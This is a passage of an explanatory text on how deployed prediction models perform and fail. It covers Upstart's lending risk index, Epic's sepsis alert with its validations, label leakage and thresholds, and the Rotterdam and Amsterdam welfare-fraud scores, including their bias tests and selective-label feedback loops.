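The 2022 error went the other way, and the index suggests how large it could have been. Upstart put the average for 2021 at around 0.8. In a November release, Upstart (2026) said that the index had been above 1.0 since early 2022 and had peaked at 1.68 in 2024. If a lender priced a loan for an index of 0.8 and payments came due when it was 1.68, the risk of default would be about twice what the lender had assumed. But Upstart only created the index afterwards, so these numbers don't show what the company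 assumed in 2021.

One number for the whole economy is also a simplification. In late 2025 the index was about 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers but quite a bit higher for people with credit scores in the low to mid 700s, according to Sanjay Datta, Upstart's chief financial officer at the time. When risk changes by different amounts across groups, the model can even rank borrowers in the wrong order. If defaults rise by 25% among borrowers with a predicted risk of 8%, and by 80% among borrowers with a predicted risk of 6%, the actual risks become 10% and 10.8%, so the group with the lower predicted risk is now more likely to default.

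### Too much caution in 2025

By 2025 Upstart was promoting its model as the fastest in the market to respond to economic change. That summer the index rose by almost 0.2, and Upstart approved fewer people, charged slightly higher rates and offered smaller loans. Then the index fell back. *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records how the company's leaders explained this to analysts in November.

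The conversion rate had dropped from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third. Upstart (2025) defines this rate as the number of loans divided by the number of genuine requests for a rate, so it depends on borrowers' choices as well as on approvals. Upstart made about 428,000 loans in the third quarter. At the second quarter's conversion rate, the same number of requests would have led to about 69,000 more.

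The model's stricter decisions were only part of the reason the rate fell. In the third quarter, Upstart had begun counting requests for home loans, which lowered the rate by less than half a percentage point. Its marketing had also brought in people who were less likely to get a loan.

The model had also raised rates because borrowers were repaying early more often. Early repayment is usually a sign of healthier finances, but a loan that ends early earns less interest to offset defaults.

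Girouard told the analysts that a model that overreacts is, in some sense, better than one that underreacts, "because it did revert". For investors in the loans, this is largely right. A lender that tightens by mistake can loosen the next month, while a loan with too low an interest rate stays that way for years. But Upstart earns its money mainly from fees on new loans, so the mistake cost its shareholders money immediately. The reversal also did not help people who had applied in August and been refused or offered a higher rate.

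The company's later figures give the argument some support. In February 2026 Upstart said that its last 12 quarterly cohorts were returning an average of 6.08 percentage points more than US government bonds, and that each was at least 2.7 points ahead. But the earliest of those cohorts dates from around the beginning of 2023, so the average no longer includes the loans made in 2021, and borrowers in the newest cohorts had hardly begun to repay.

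American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) quotes John Hecht of Jefferies, who called the explanation confusing and at odds with the rest of the market. David Scharf of Citizens wrote that such "misreads" made the returns on Upstart's loans less certain. Upstart's shares opened almost 15% lower the next day.

On the call, one analyst said that nearly every other lender he covered was reporting good volumes and repayments, and asked what Upstart's "black box" had detected. Gu replied that other lenders watch for loans they have written off, which can take 180 days from the first missed payment, so Upstart might notice a problem three to six months earlier. This is plausible in general, but the signal had faded before any write-offs at other lenders could confirm it. Gu conceded that in hindsight one could call the tightening a bit of an error,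 and attributed part of it to noise in the data.

Shareholders have sued over both kinds of mistake. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Shareholder Alert* (2022) announced a suit on behalf of people who bought Upstart securities between March 2021 and May 2022. According to Rosen Law Firm's summary, the suit alleged that the model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates. The second suit, from April 2026, alleges that Upstart failed to disclose how often Model 22, the version it launched in May 2025, overreacted to bad economic signals. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) described this allegation as somewhat surprising, because lenders usually get into trouble for being too generous.

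### Correcting slowly or quickly

Anyone who recalibrates a model has to decide how much weight to give the latest month. Upstart keeps its own method secret, but exponential smoothing, a standard technique, illustrates the choice:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest reading

The weight α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the true index jumps from 1.0 to 1.5 and stays there. After three months, the estimate has reached 1.50 with α = 0.8 but only 1.24 with α = 0.2, so a lender using the lower weight is still charging too little.

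Suppose that the true index is steady, but each monthly reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The slow estimate then has a standard deviation of about 0.03 and the fast one about 0.08, so the fast lender keeps tightening and loosening even though the index hasn't changed. Statisticians call this kind of error variance, and a fast correction always has more of it. A slow correction has more bias, which is the error from lagging behind a real change.

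The random error comes from the limited number of borrowers. If a lender expects 100 people to fall behind in a month, chance will typically move the count by about 10, or 10%. Halving that relative error takes four times as many borrowers. The lender can get them by combining four months of data, which delays the response, or by combining different groups, which hides trouble that affects only one group. Gu wanted the model to detect problems in small groups such as federal employees or service workers, whose readings are noisier than those for all borrowers.

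Upstart responded by reducing the noise. Gu said that new techniques had cut the measurement error by about half, and he expected unwanted monthly swings in conversion to shrink by about as much. If the techniques extract more information from the same data, the model can become more stable without reacting more slowly. If they average over a longer period, Upstart has accepted more bias in exchange for less variance. Gu didn't give enough detail to tell which, although Girouard expected the model to become "a little less responsive".

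In 2026, after Gu had succeeded Girouard as chief executive, the index averaged 1.41 in the second quarter and 1.5 in the third, and Upstart tightened again. AlphaSense's *Upstart Holdings Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the company's November call, reports management's estimate that third-quarter lending of $4.1 billion would have been at least $370 million higher without the increase. Outside evidence supported this tightening more than the one in 2025, since prices were rising twice as fast as wages and other companies' data also showed more late payments.

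Small movements in the index now have large effects on lending. Management estimated that each rise of 0.01 could reduce daily lending by roughly 1% to 2%. The index rose from 1.49 in early October to 1.53 in early November, which by that estimate could cut daily lending by about 4% to 8%. On 3 December, Upstart (2026) reported that the index was back at 1.49. Repayments on the loans priced in November will help show whether the higher reading was justified, but most are not due for years.

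## Epic's sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Upstart can compare its forecasts with the repayments on every loan and release a new model within months. By contrast, Epic Systems, which supplies the medical record software for more than 40% of the US acute care market, fitted the first version of its sepsis alarm once, on patients from three health systems. Hundreds of other hospitals then used the same formula on their own patients.

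Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves survival, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses.

### How version 1 raises an alert

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which has the same formula as the bank's fraud model but adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. One common choice is to minimise

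average log loss + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

where a larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero and makes the model less likely to fit quirks of its examples. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe its coefficients as static, meaning that the weights don't adjust to the hospital or the year.

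The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and each hospital chose its own. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alert in two Houston emergency departments. When a doctor or nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score has reached 6, a message interrupts their work. The clinician then decides whether to order tests or treatment.

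### The Michigan test

Epic told its customers that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hospitals could not assume they would get the same result without an external validation, a test of a finished model on data from a place or time that the developers did not use. Wong, Otles and colleagues carried one out at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, leaving out those in which the alerts could have affected treatment.

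The AUC was 0.63. With a threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm's sensitivity was 33%. Its PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the 843 correct flags would not have helped much, because doctors had already given all but 183 of those patients timely antibiotics. Those 183 were about one in every 38 patients flagged.

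Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The second point is fair, since 183 earlier treatments could be worth several thousand extra checks. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain the result, because 6 was within Epic's recommended range, a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

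### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to define it from the records. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, explained the disagreement with Epic in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

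The definition of sepsis can change the results considerably. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's later version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, using three established definitions. For the same patients and scores, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.

The timing of the scores makes an even larger difference. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They kept the definition the same and changed only which scores they counted:

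| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (a test for bacteria) or lactate (a blood test for poor circulation). Before any such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its PPV of 5% was about the same as the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis, so an alert gave the doctor almost no information about whether a patient had sepsis.

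### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2.00 pm and orders antibiotics. At 2.15 the software recalculates the score, which now includes the weight for antibiotics, and the score passes 6. At 3.00 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that compares the alert only with the formal criteria counts the alert as a correct prediction made 45 minutes early, even though the doctor had already acted.

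Researchers call this label leakage because an input contains information about the answer that would not be available when the prediction is needed. The input really is associated with the answer, so training gives it a large weight, and using it raises the model's score on a held-out test from the same hospitals. In the Michigan data, a sign of treatment appeared before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of sepsis cases.

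Leakage probably explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier scores are also based on fewer test results. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so much of the fall may come from the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier.

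Ostermayer and colleagues found similar results in Houston, where they studied 145,885 emergency encounters in 2023. In encounters with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis began within the next six hours, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. When sepsis at any time during the stay counted, including before the alert, sensitivity was 41.5% and PPV was 31.4%.

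A model that gives weight to doctors' orders also depends on local habits. If one hospital gives antibiotics at the first fever and another waits for test results, an order for antibiotics indicates a different risk of sepsis at each.

### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic changed the mix of patients in many hospitals within a few weeks, while version 1 and its threshold stayed the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, there were 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients. Three weeks after, there were 1,363 a day among 6,634 patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

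Part of this rise came from cancelled operations, which kept many healthier patients away. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a sicker mix of patients, including those with COVID-19.

The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the additional alerts may have been at least as accurate as the earlier ones. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19. But hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and nurses had less time to check alerts. The University of Michigan turned off the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

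### Version 2 and four different thresholds

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees in place of logistic regression, and each hospital can adjust its parameters using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. For comparison, they found the score at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

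| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site. Comparing its AUC with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because version 1 had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on these newer patients. Many of the newer patients were emergency patients who went home within hours, and any reasonable model can distinguish most of those from patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 had an AUC of 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

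Version 2 also depends less on doctors' suspicions, although it still uses medication as an input. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger fall at Mass General Brigham, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

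A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's cut-off. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because it would no longer flag patients who score from 14 to 36. Emory would catch more cases with Michigan's cut-off of 14, but it would also raise more false alarms.

One reason is that local adjustment gave each site different parameters, so a score of 30 in Oregon may not mean the same as a score of 30 in Cleveland. The patients also differ, because Michigan and Oregon contributed large specialist hospitals, where patients stay longer and more of them develop sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict. Even with shared parameters, the sites would probably need different cut-offs to reach the same sensitivity.

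The cost formula from the bank example partly solves this problem. If two hospitals had well-calibrated probabilities and the same costs for false alarms and missed cases, both should act at the same probability, even if their sensitivities differed as a result. But Epic's score is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

PPV also depends on how common sepsis is, just as the bank's PPV depended on the fraud rate. If s is sensitivity, c is specificity and π is the share of encounters with sepsis, then

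PPV = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

Oregon's model has a lower specificity than MetroHealth's but a higher PPV, because sepsis is more common among Oregon's patients. If Oregon had MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8%, its PPV would fall from 26% to about 8%.

A hospital therefore has to choose its threshold using its own records, and small hospitals may not have enough cases. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, it needs n sepsis cases such that

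1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 369. MetroHealth had 1,850 cases in about a year, so it could collect that many in under three months. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 between them in five and a half months, so each would need more than three years.

The 60% figure from Wong, Currey and colleagues also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without complete blood count results. Epic advises against using scores from that hour unless those results are available. In Michigan, the excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

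### How many alerts staff receive

False alarms take up staff time, and clinicians who see many of them may start to ignore alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. At the 60% cut-off, Michigan's one hospital would wrongly flag about 44 patients a day, and Emory's six hospitals together about 52. These figures count each patient once, but a patient's score can cross the cut-off many times during a stay.

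Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured the difference this makes. They ran version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, without adjusting it locally or showing staff the scores. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for an initial evaluation.

First they gave each patient a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. This method discards false alerts that came long before a patient developed sepsis.

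They then tested how well the score at each hour predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. This hourly test is closer to what a nurse experiences, because a nurse has to respond to an alert without knowing how the stay will end. Local adjustment may help, since the four-system study had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 in a similar test with a 12-hour limit.

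Hospitals can reduce interruptions by muting further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this but note that it doesn't make the alerts more accurate. Muting may also hide useful alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts for patients about to develop sepsis.

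### Version 1 is still in use

According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. By then, version 2 had been out for almost three years, and version 1's training data were more than nine years old. Harris Health, which runs the two Houston hospitals, had started using version 1 in December 2022, a month after version 2 came out.

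*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and calculated an average AUC of 0.65. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic objected that the review mostly covered its first-generation models, and the company cited the four-system study of version 2. All three sepsis studies did test version 1, but the result was still relevant to the many organisations that had not switched to version 2.

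The average also has weaknesses that Epic didn't mention. Two of the three studies come from the same Michigan hospital and cover overlapping dates, so the total of 922,754 hospitalisations counts some patients twice. The third covers nine hospitals in one network, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72, so an average is a poor guide to any one of them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In such hospitals, patients without sepsis are often very ill too, so they are harder to tell apart from those with it.

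### The model for children

Epic also offers a separate model for children, developed at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio. In October 2026, TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reported a study of 166,943 visits to eight emergency departments in New York. The model caught 36% of the 189 sepsis cases with a PPV of 3%, which works out to about 68 correct alerts and 2,200 false ones.

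The low PPV is partly due to how rare sepsis is in children. Only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so a PPV of 3% is still about 26 times the average risk. The low sensitivity is harder to excuse, because a child without an alert may seem safer than they are. The model's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged children who did not have sepsis, was 99%, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 99.9%.

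Sensitivity was only 22% for Black children, and it was also lower for children under five and at smaller hospitals. There were 189 cases in total, so each of these estimates is based on few children and the size of the gap is uncertain. A hospital that tested only overall sensitivity would miss such a gap.

Epic replied that the study defined sepsis differently from the model, and that each hospital configures the model for its patients. Epic also cited a study from Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, apparently *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which compared care before and after two emergency departments introduced a sepsis model. An alert to the nurse prompted a short meeting of clinicians about the child. Children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, although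 the antibiotic result was borderline. The share of children who died within 30 days fell from 45 of 741 to 52 of 1,114, which could be due to chance. The model was also less accurate than its vendor had reported.

### Evidence that alerts can help

The Atlanta result shows that a sepsis model can be less accurate than advertised and still speed up treatment. The benefit depends on the model's score, who receives the alert, and what they do next.

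There is some evidence of benefit for adults too. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* describes a study of about 11,500 patients that linked Epic's first model to 4% lower sepsis mortality. The hospital first ran the model in the background, then began alerting staff to scores of 5 or more. Other changes in care between the two periods could have contributed to the lower mortality.

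A randomised trial avoids this problem, and MetroHealth ran one in its emergency department using Epic's first model. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues published the results in 2022. The hospital randomly chose which patients' alerts to show to the doctors and a pharmacist and which to hide. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. The trial had about 600 patients, too few to reliably measure an effect on deaths. It tested the alert together with the message to the pharmacist, so the difference can't be attributed to the model alone.

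Epic's Deterioration Index, a separate model that predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death, has lost less performance than the sepsis model outside the hospitals where Epic tested it. Patel and colleagues calculated an average AUC of 0.79 from seven studies, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. One likely reason is that a transfer or death has a clear time in the records, while the start of sepsis depends on the definition. Researchers have also linked automated alerts from the index to lower mortality, but this association doesn't establish that the alerts saved lives.

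The largest study of whether sepsis alerts help patients examined a rival system from Johns Hopkins University, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in May 2026. In 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues published results from five hospitals, covering 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. The study did not assign patients at random, however. Clinicians may respond fastest when a case is clear or the ward is well staffed, and either could improve a patient's chances even without an alert.

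## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A welfare office learns whether someone broke the benefit rules only if it investigates that person, whereas a hospital eventually learns which of its patients had sepsis whether or not an alarm went off. The welfare office's records therefore mostly describe people it had some reason to check. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both trained classifiers on such records. Rotterdam used its model for about four years, while Amsterdam abandoned its model after a pilot of a few months.

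Outsiders can rarely examine systems like these. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems governments use. However, Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained Rotterdam's trained model, and Amsterdam agreed to run the journalists' tests on its own data.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

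About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, too many for the city to check regularly. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, that gave each of them a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and referred people in the top tenth for investigation, an average of about 1,000 a year. Some investigations involved only documents such as bank statements. In others, investigators visited people's homes and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead to a benefit cut or a large repayment demand.

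The model consisted of 500 gradient-boosted trees, each of which applied up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data. The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, children, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) reports that the length of a person's last romantic relationship was also an input. Another input used 265 codes to record the language a person spoke. Many people had the code 0, which the city could not explain.

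The labels came from past investigations, and "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The model therefore estimated the chance that an investigator would find any breach of the rules.

It did this only moderately well. According to internal documents, it performed 50% better than random selection. When the city investigated people at random, it found a violation in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, 1,000 referrals would uncover about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 people would be investigated with no violation found.

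The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell studied the model's ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of innocent people flagged at every threshold. The curve ran only slightly above the diagonal line that random scores would produce, and Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing". Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) reported that from 2018 to 2021 the model's referrals had led to more stopped benefits and repayment claims than random selection had. The two views are compatible, since a weak ranking can still do better than random selection. But a modest gain is a poor justification for using hundreds of personal details, some of which are caseworkers' opinions.

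### Changing one trait at a time

To find out how a trait such as gender affected the score, the journalists made two copies of the training records. They changed everyone to a man in one copy and to a woman in the other, and left the rest of each record alone. They ran both copies through the model and compared how many people scored above the cut-off for the top tenth.

Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the threshold. When the journalists changed all the inputs about command of Dutch, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to score above it as people with good Dutch. Changing several characteristics together had larger effects. A copy of the data in which everyone was a migrant mother had more than five times as many high scores as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

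Comparing the real men and women would have understated the effect of gender. On average, women scored only 0.01 higher than men in the original records, but almost 0.02 higher when gender was the only difference. Other traits, perhaps better Dutch skills, lowered women's scores in the original records.

Age affected the scores most, and younger people scored higher. Only 52 people in the training data, about 0.4%, were under 27, although this age group made up about 7% of recipients. A decision tree gives the same value to everyone on the same side of a cut-off, so young people's scores must have depended largely on what investigators had found among older people.

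The test shows that gender and language affected the scores directly, but not whether the differences were accurate. Rotterdam withheld the labels, so the journalists could not check whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often, or whether the model made more mistakes about them. They had the input records only because the city had accidentally left them in the code of a file of charts. About half the people in those records had a violation, so the scores, and the cut-off calculated from them, were higher than among ordinary recipients. Some of the altered records described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. The journalists tested only the version of the model from 2020 and 2021, although the city retrained it every year.

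The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination to select people as high risk because of their language. This objection would apply even if the scores were accurate.

Rotterdam could have noticed some of this itself. Its code included a script to check whether the top tenth contained too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city's handbook for data scientists didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

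Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's court of audit, warned in *Gekleurde technologie* (2021) that low literacy could act as a proxy for characteristics such as ethnic origin. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods. Rotterdam changed the model's selection of variables four times and put the model on hold in mid-2021. The city later said that internal assessments had found bias that it could not remove.

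### Labels that exist only for some people

Half the people in Rotterdam's training data had a violation, compared with 21% in the random sample. The difference comes from selective labels. Somebody first decides whom to investigate. In Rotterdam, people could be selected through a random draw, an anonymous tip, a themed check (of all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, for instance) or, after the first year, the model. The investigation then produces a label, and the developers train the model only on people with labels, because they don't know whether the others had violations.

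A model trained on past investigations learns how often investigators find violations among the kinds of people they chose to investigate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this rate can differ from the rate among all people with the same characteristics. Rotterdam trained its model on people who had been investigated and used it to rank everyone.

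Courts and hospitals have the same difficulty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the example of a judge, who learns whether a defendant would miss the trial only after releasing that defendant. Medical researchers have known of a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only some patients have the definitive test afterward.

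A welfare office's labels come largely from people who looked risky, whereas a lender's come from people who looked safe, because refused applicants have no loan to repay. In both cases some outcomes are missing, and they would be missing even if the decisions had no effect on what people did. This differs from a school's dropout warning, which can change the outcome itself by leading the school to help the pupil.

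### How referrals can confirm themselves

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 welfare recipients, 200 of whom have broken the rules. The city doesn't know this. It investigates 300 people in North and 100 in South, choosing at random within each district.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recipients who broke the rules | 200 | 200 |
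| Investigations | 300 | 100 |
| Violations found | 60 | 20 |
| Violations per investigation | 20% | 20% |
| Known violations per recipient | 6% | 2% |

If developers label everyone without a known violation as honest, the model learns that people in North are three times as risky. The next year, the city sends investigators to North for all 400 visits. At the same true rates, they find 80 violations there and none in South, so the year's records show violation rates of 8% in North and 0% in South. These records seem to confirm the model's prediction, although the districts are identical.

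Rotterdam avoided this mistake by training only on people it had investigated. In the example, that gives the correct 20% for both districts, but only because the city chose people at random within each district.

Suppose instead that South's 100 investigations were a themed check of a group in which only 5% had broken the rules. The model learns a risk of 5% for South and 20% for North, and the city again sends all 400 investigations to North. Investigators find 80 violations, matching the predicted 20%. Nobody investigates South, so the figure of 5% stays in the model.

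An overestimated risk is easier to correct. If South's 100 investigations followed good tips and found 50 violations, the model would learn a risk of 50% and the city would send the next 400 investigations there. At the true rate of 20%, these would find 80 violations, lowering the combined rate to 26%. Retraining on a model's own referrals therefore tends to correct risks that are too high but not risks that are too low.

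Overestimates can also persist if investigators search harder where they expect fraud. A home visit may reveal small errors that a document check would miss, and in Rotterdam those errors also counted as fraud. The city says its officials follow the same procedure for everyone and don't know how a person was selected, which should limit this effect.

A lender faces the reverse problem, because it doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a model as far from the right one as the allowed range of models permits. In the paper's example, 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another, and everyone has the favourable outcome, which in lending means repaying. Raising the model's single weight raises the small group's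 score and lowers the large group's. With complete data, the best weight is zero. But a lender that starts with any positive weight accepts only the small group and sees all of them repay. Retraining then raises the weight to its maximum, which gives the large group the lowest possible score.

The example is deliberately extreme, but it doesn't depend on dishonest data or a change in people's behaviour. Valdrighi and colleagues propose using a range of plausible repayment rates for the people a lender refuses, and training the model against the worst case. In their lending simulations, this came close to training with every label. The method still requires outside knowledge of the range, and a range of 0% to 100% adds little.

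Random investigations supply that knowledge directly. Rotterdam already carried out some, but mixed their results with those from themed checks and the model's referrals. It decided to train a planned successor to the model only on people it had selected at random. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent committee's advice on the Rotterdam case, also recommended random samples, alongside risk profiles written by experts, to break feedback loops.

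Investigating a random sample would burden many people who had broken no rule, about 79 of every 100. Random samples also don't guarantee a good model, because unbiased examples can still contain too little information to predict violations. The city was therefore wrong to write that a model trained on random investigations is by definition more effective than random selection.

### Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56

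Amsterdam knew about the Dutch scandals over fraud algorithms when it began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. Smart Check scored new welfare applications to decide which ones an investigator should look at. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found a problem, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, which in its simplest form adds up a separate curve for each feature:

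z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

An official can therefore see how much each feature added to an applicant's score, which is not practical with Rotterdam's 500 trees. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an employee who checked whether they needed investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, a second employee then investigated and a third made the final decision.

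The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. As with the hospitals' sepsis alarms, a cut-off chosen for one population can mean something different in another.

Bayes' rule shows how different. Write π for the share of applications that need investigation, and use odds instead of probabilities. For an application with features x,

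odds of needing investigation = [p(x | needed) / p(x | not needed)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket compares how common these features are in the two kinds of application. Under label shift it stays the same, and only π changes. Dividing the equation for the new population by the one for the training data cancels the first bracket and leaves

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

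Elkan's method applied this same correction to the bank's fraud scores. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. The base-rate odds are 1 at the training share of 50%, and 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075, at a share of 7%. The corrected odds are therefore 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%.

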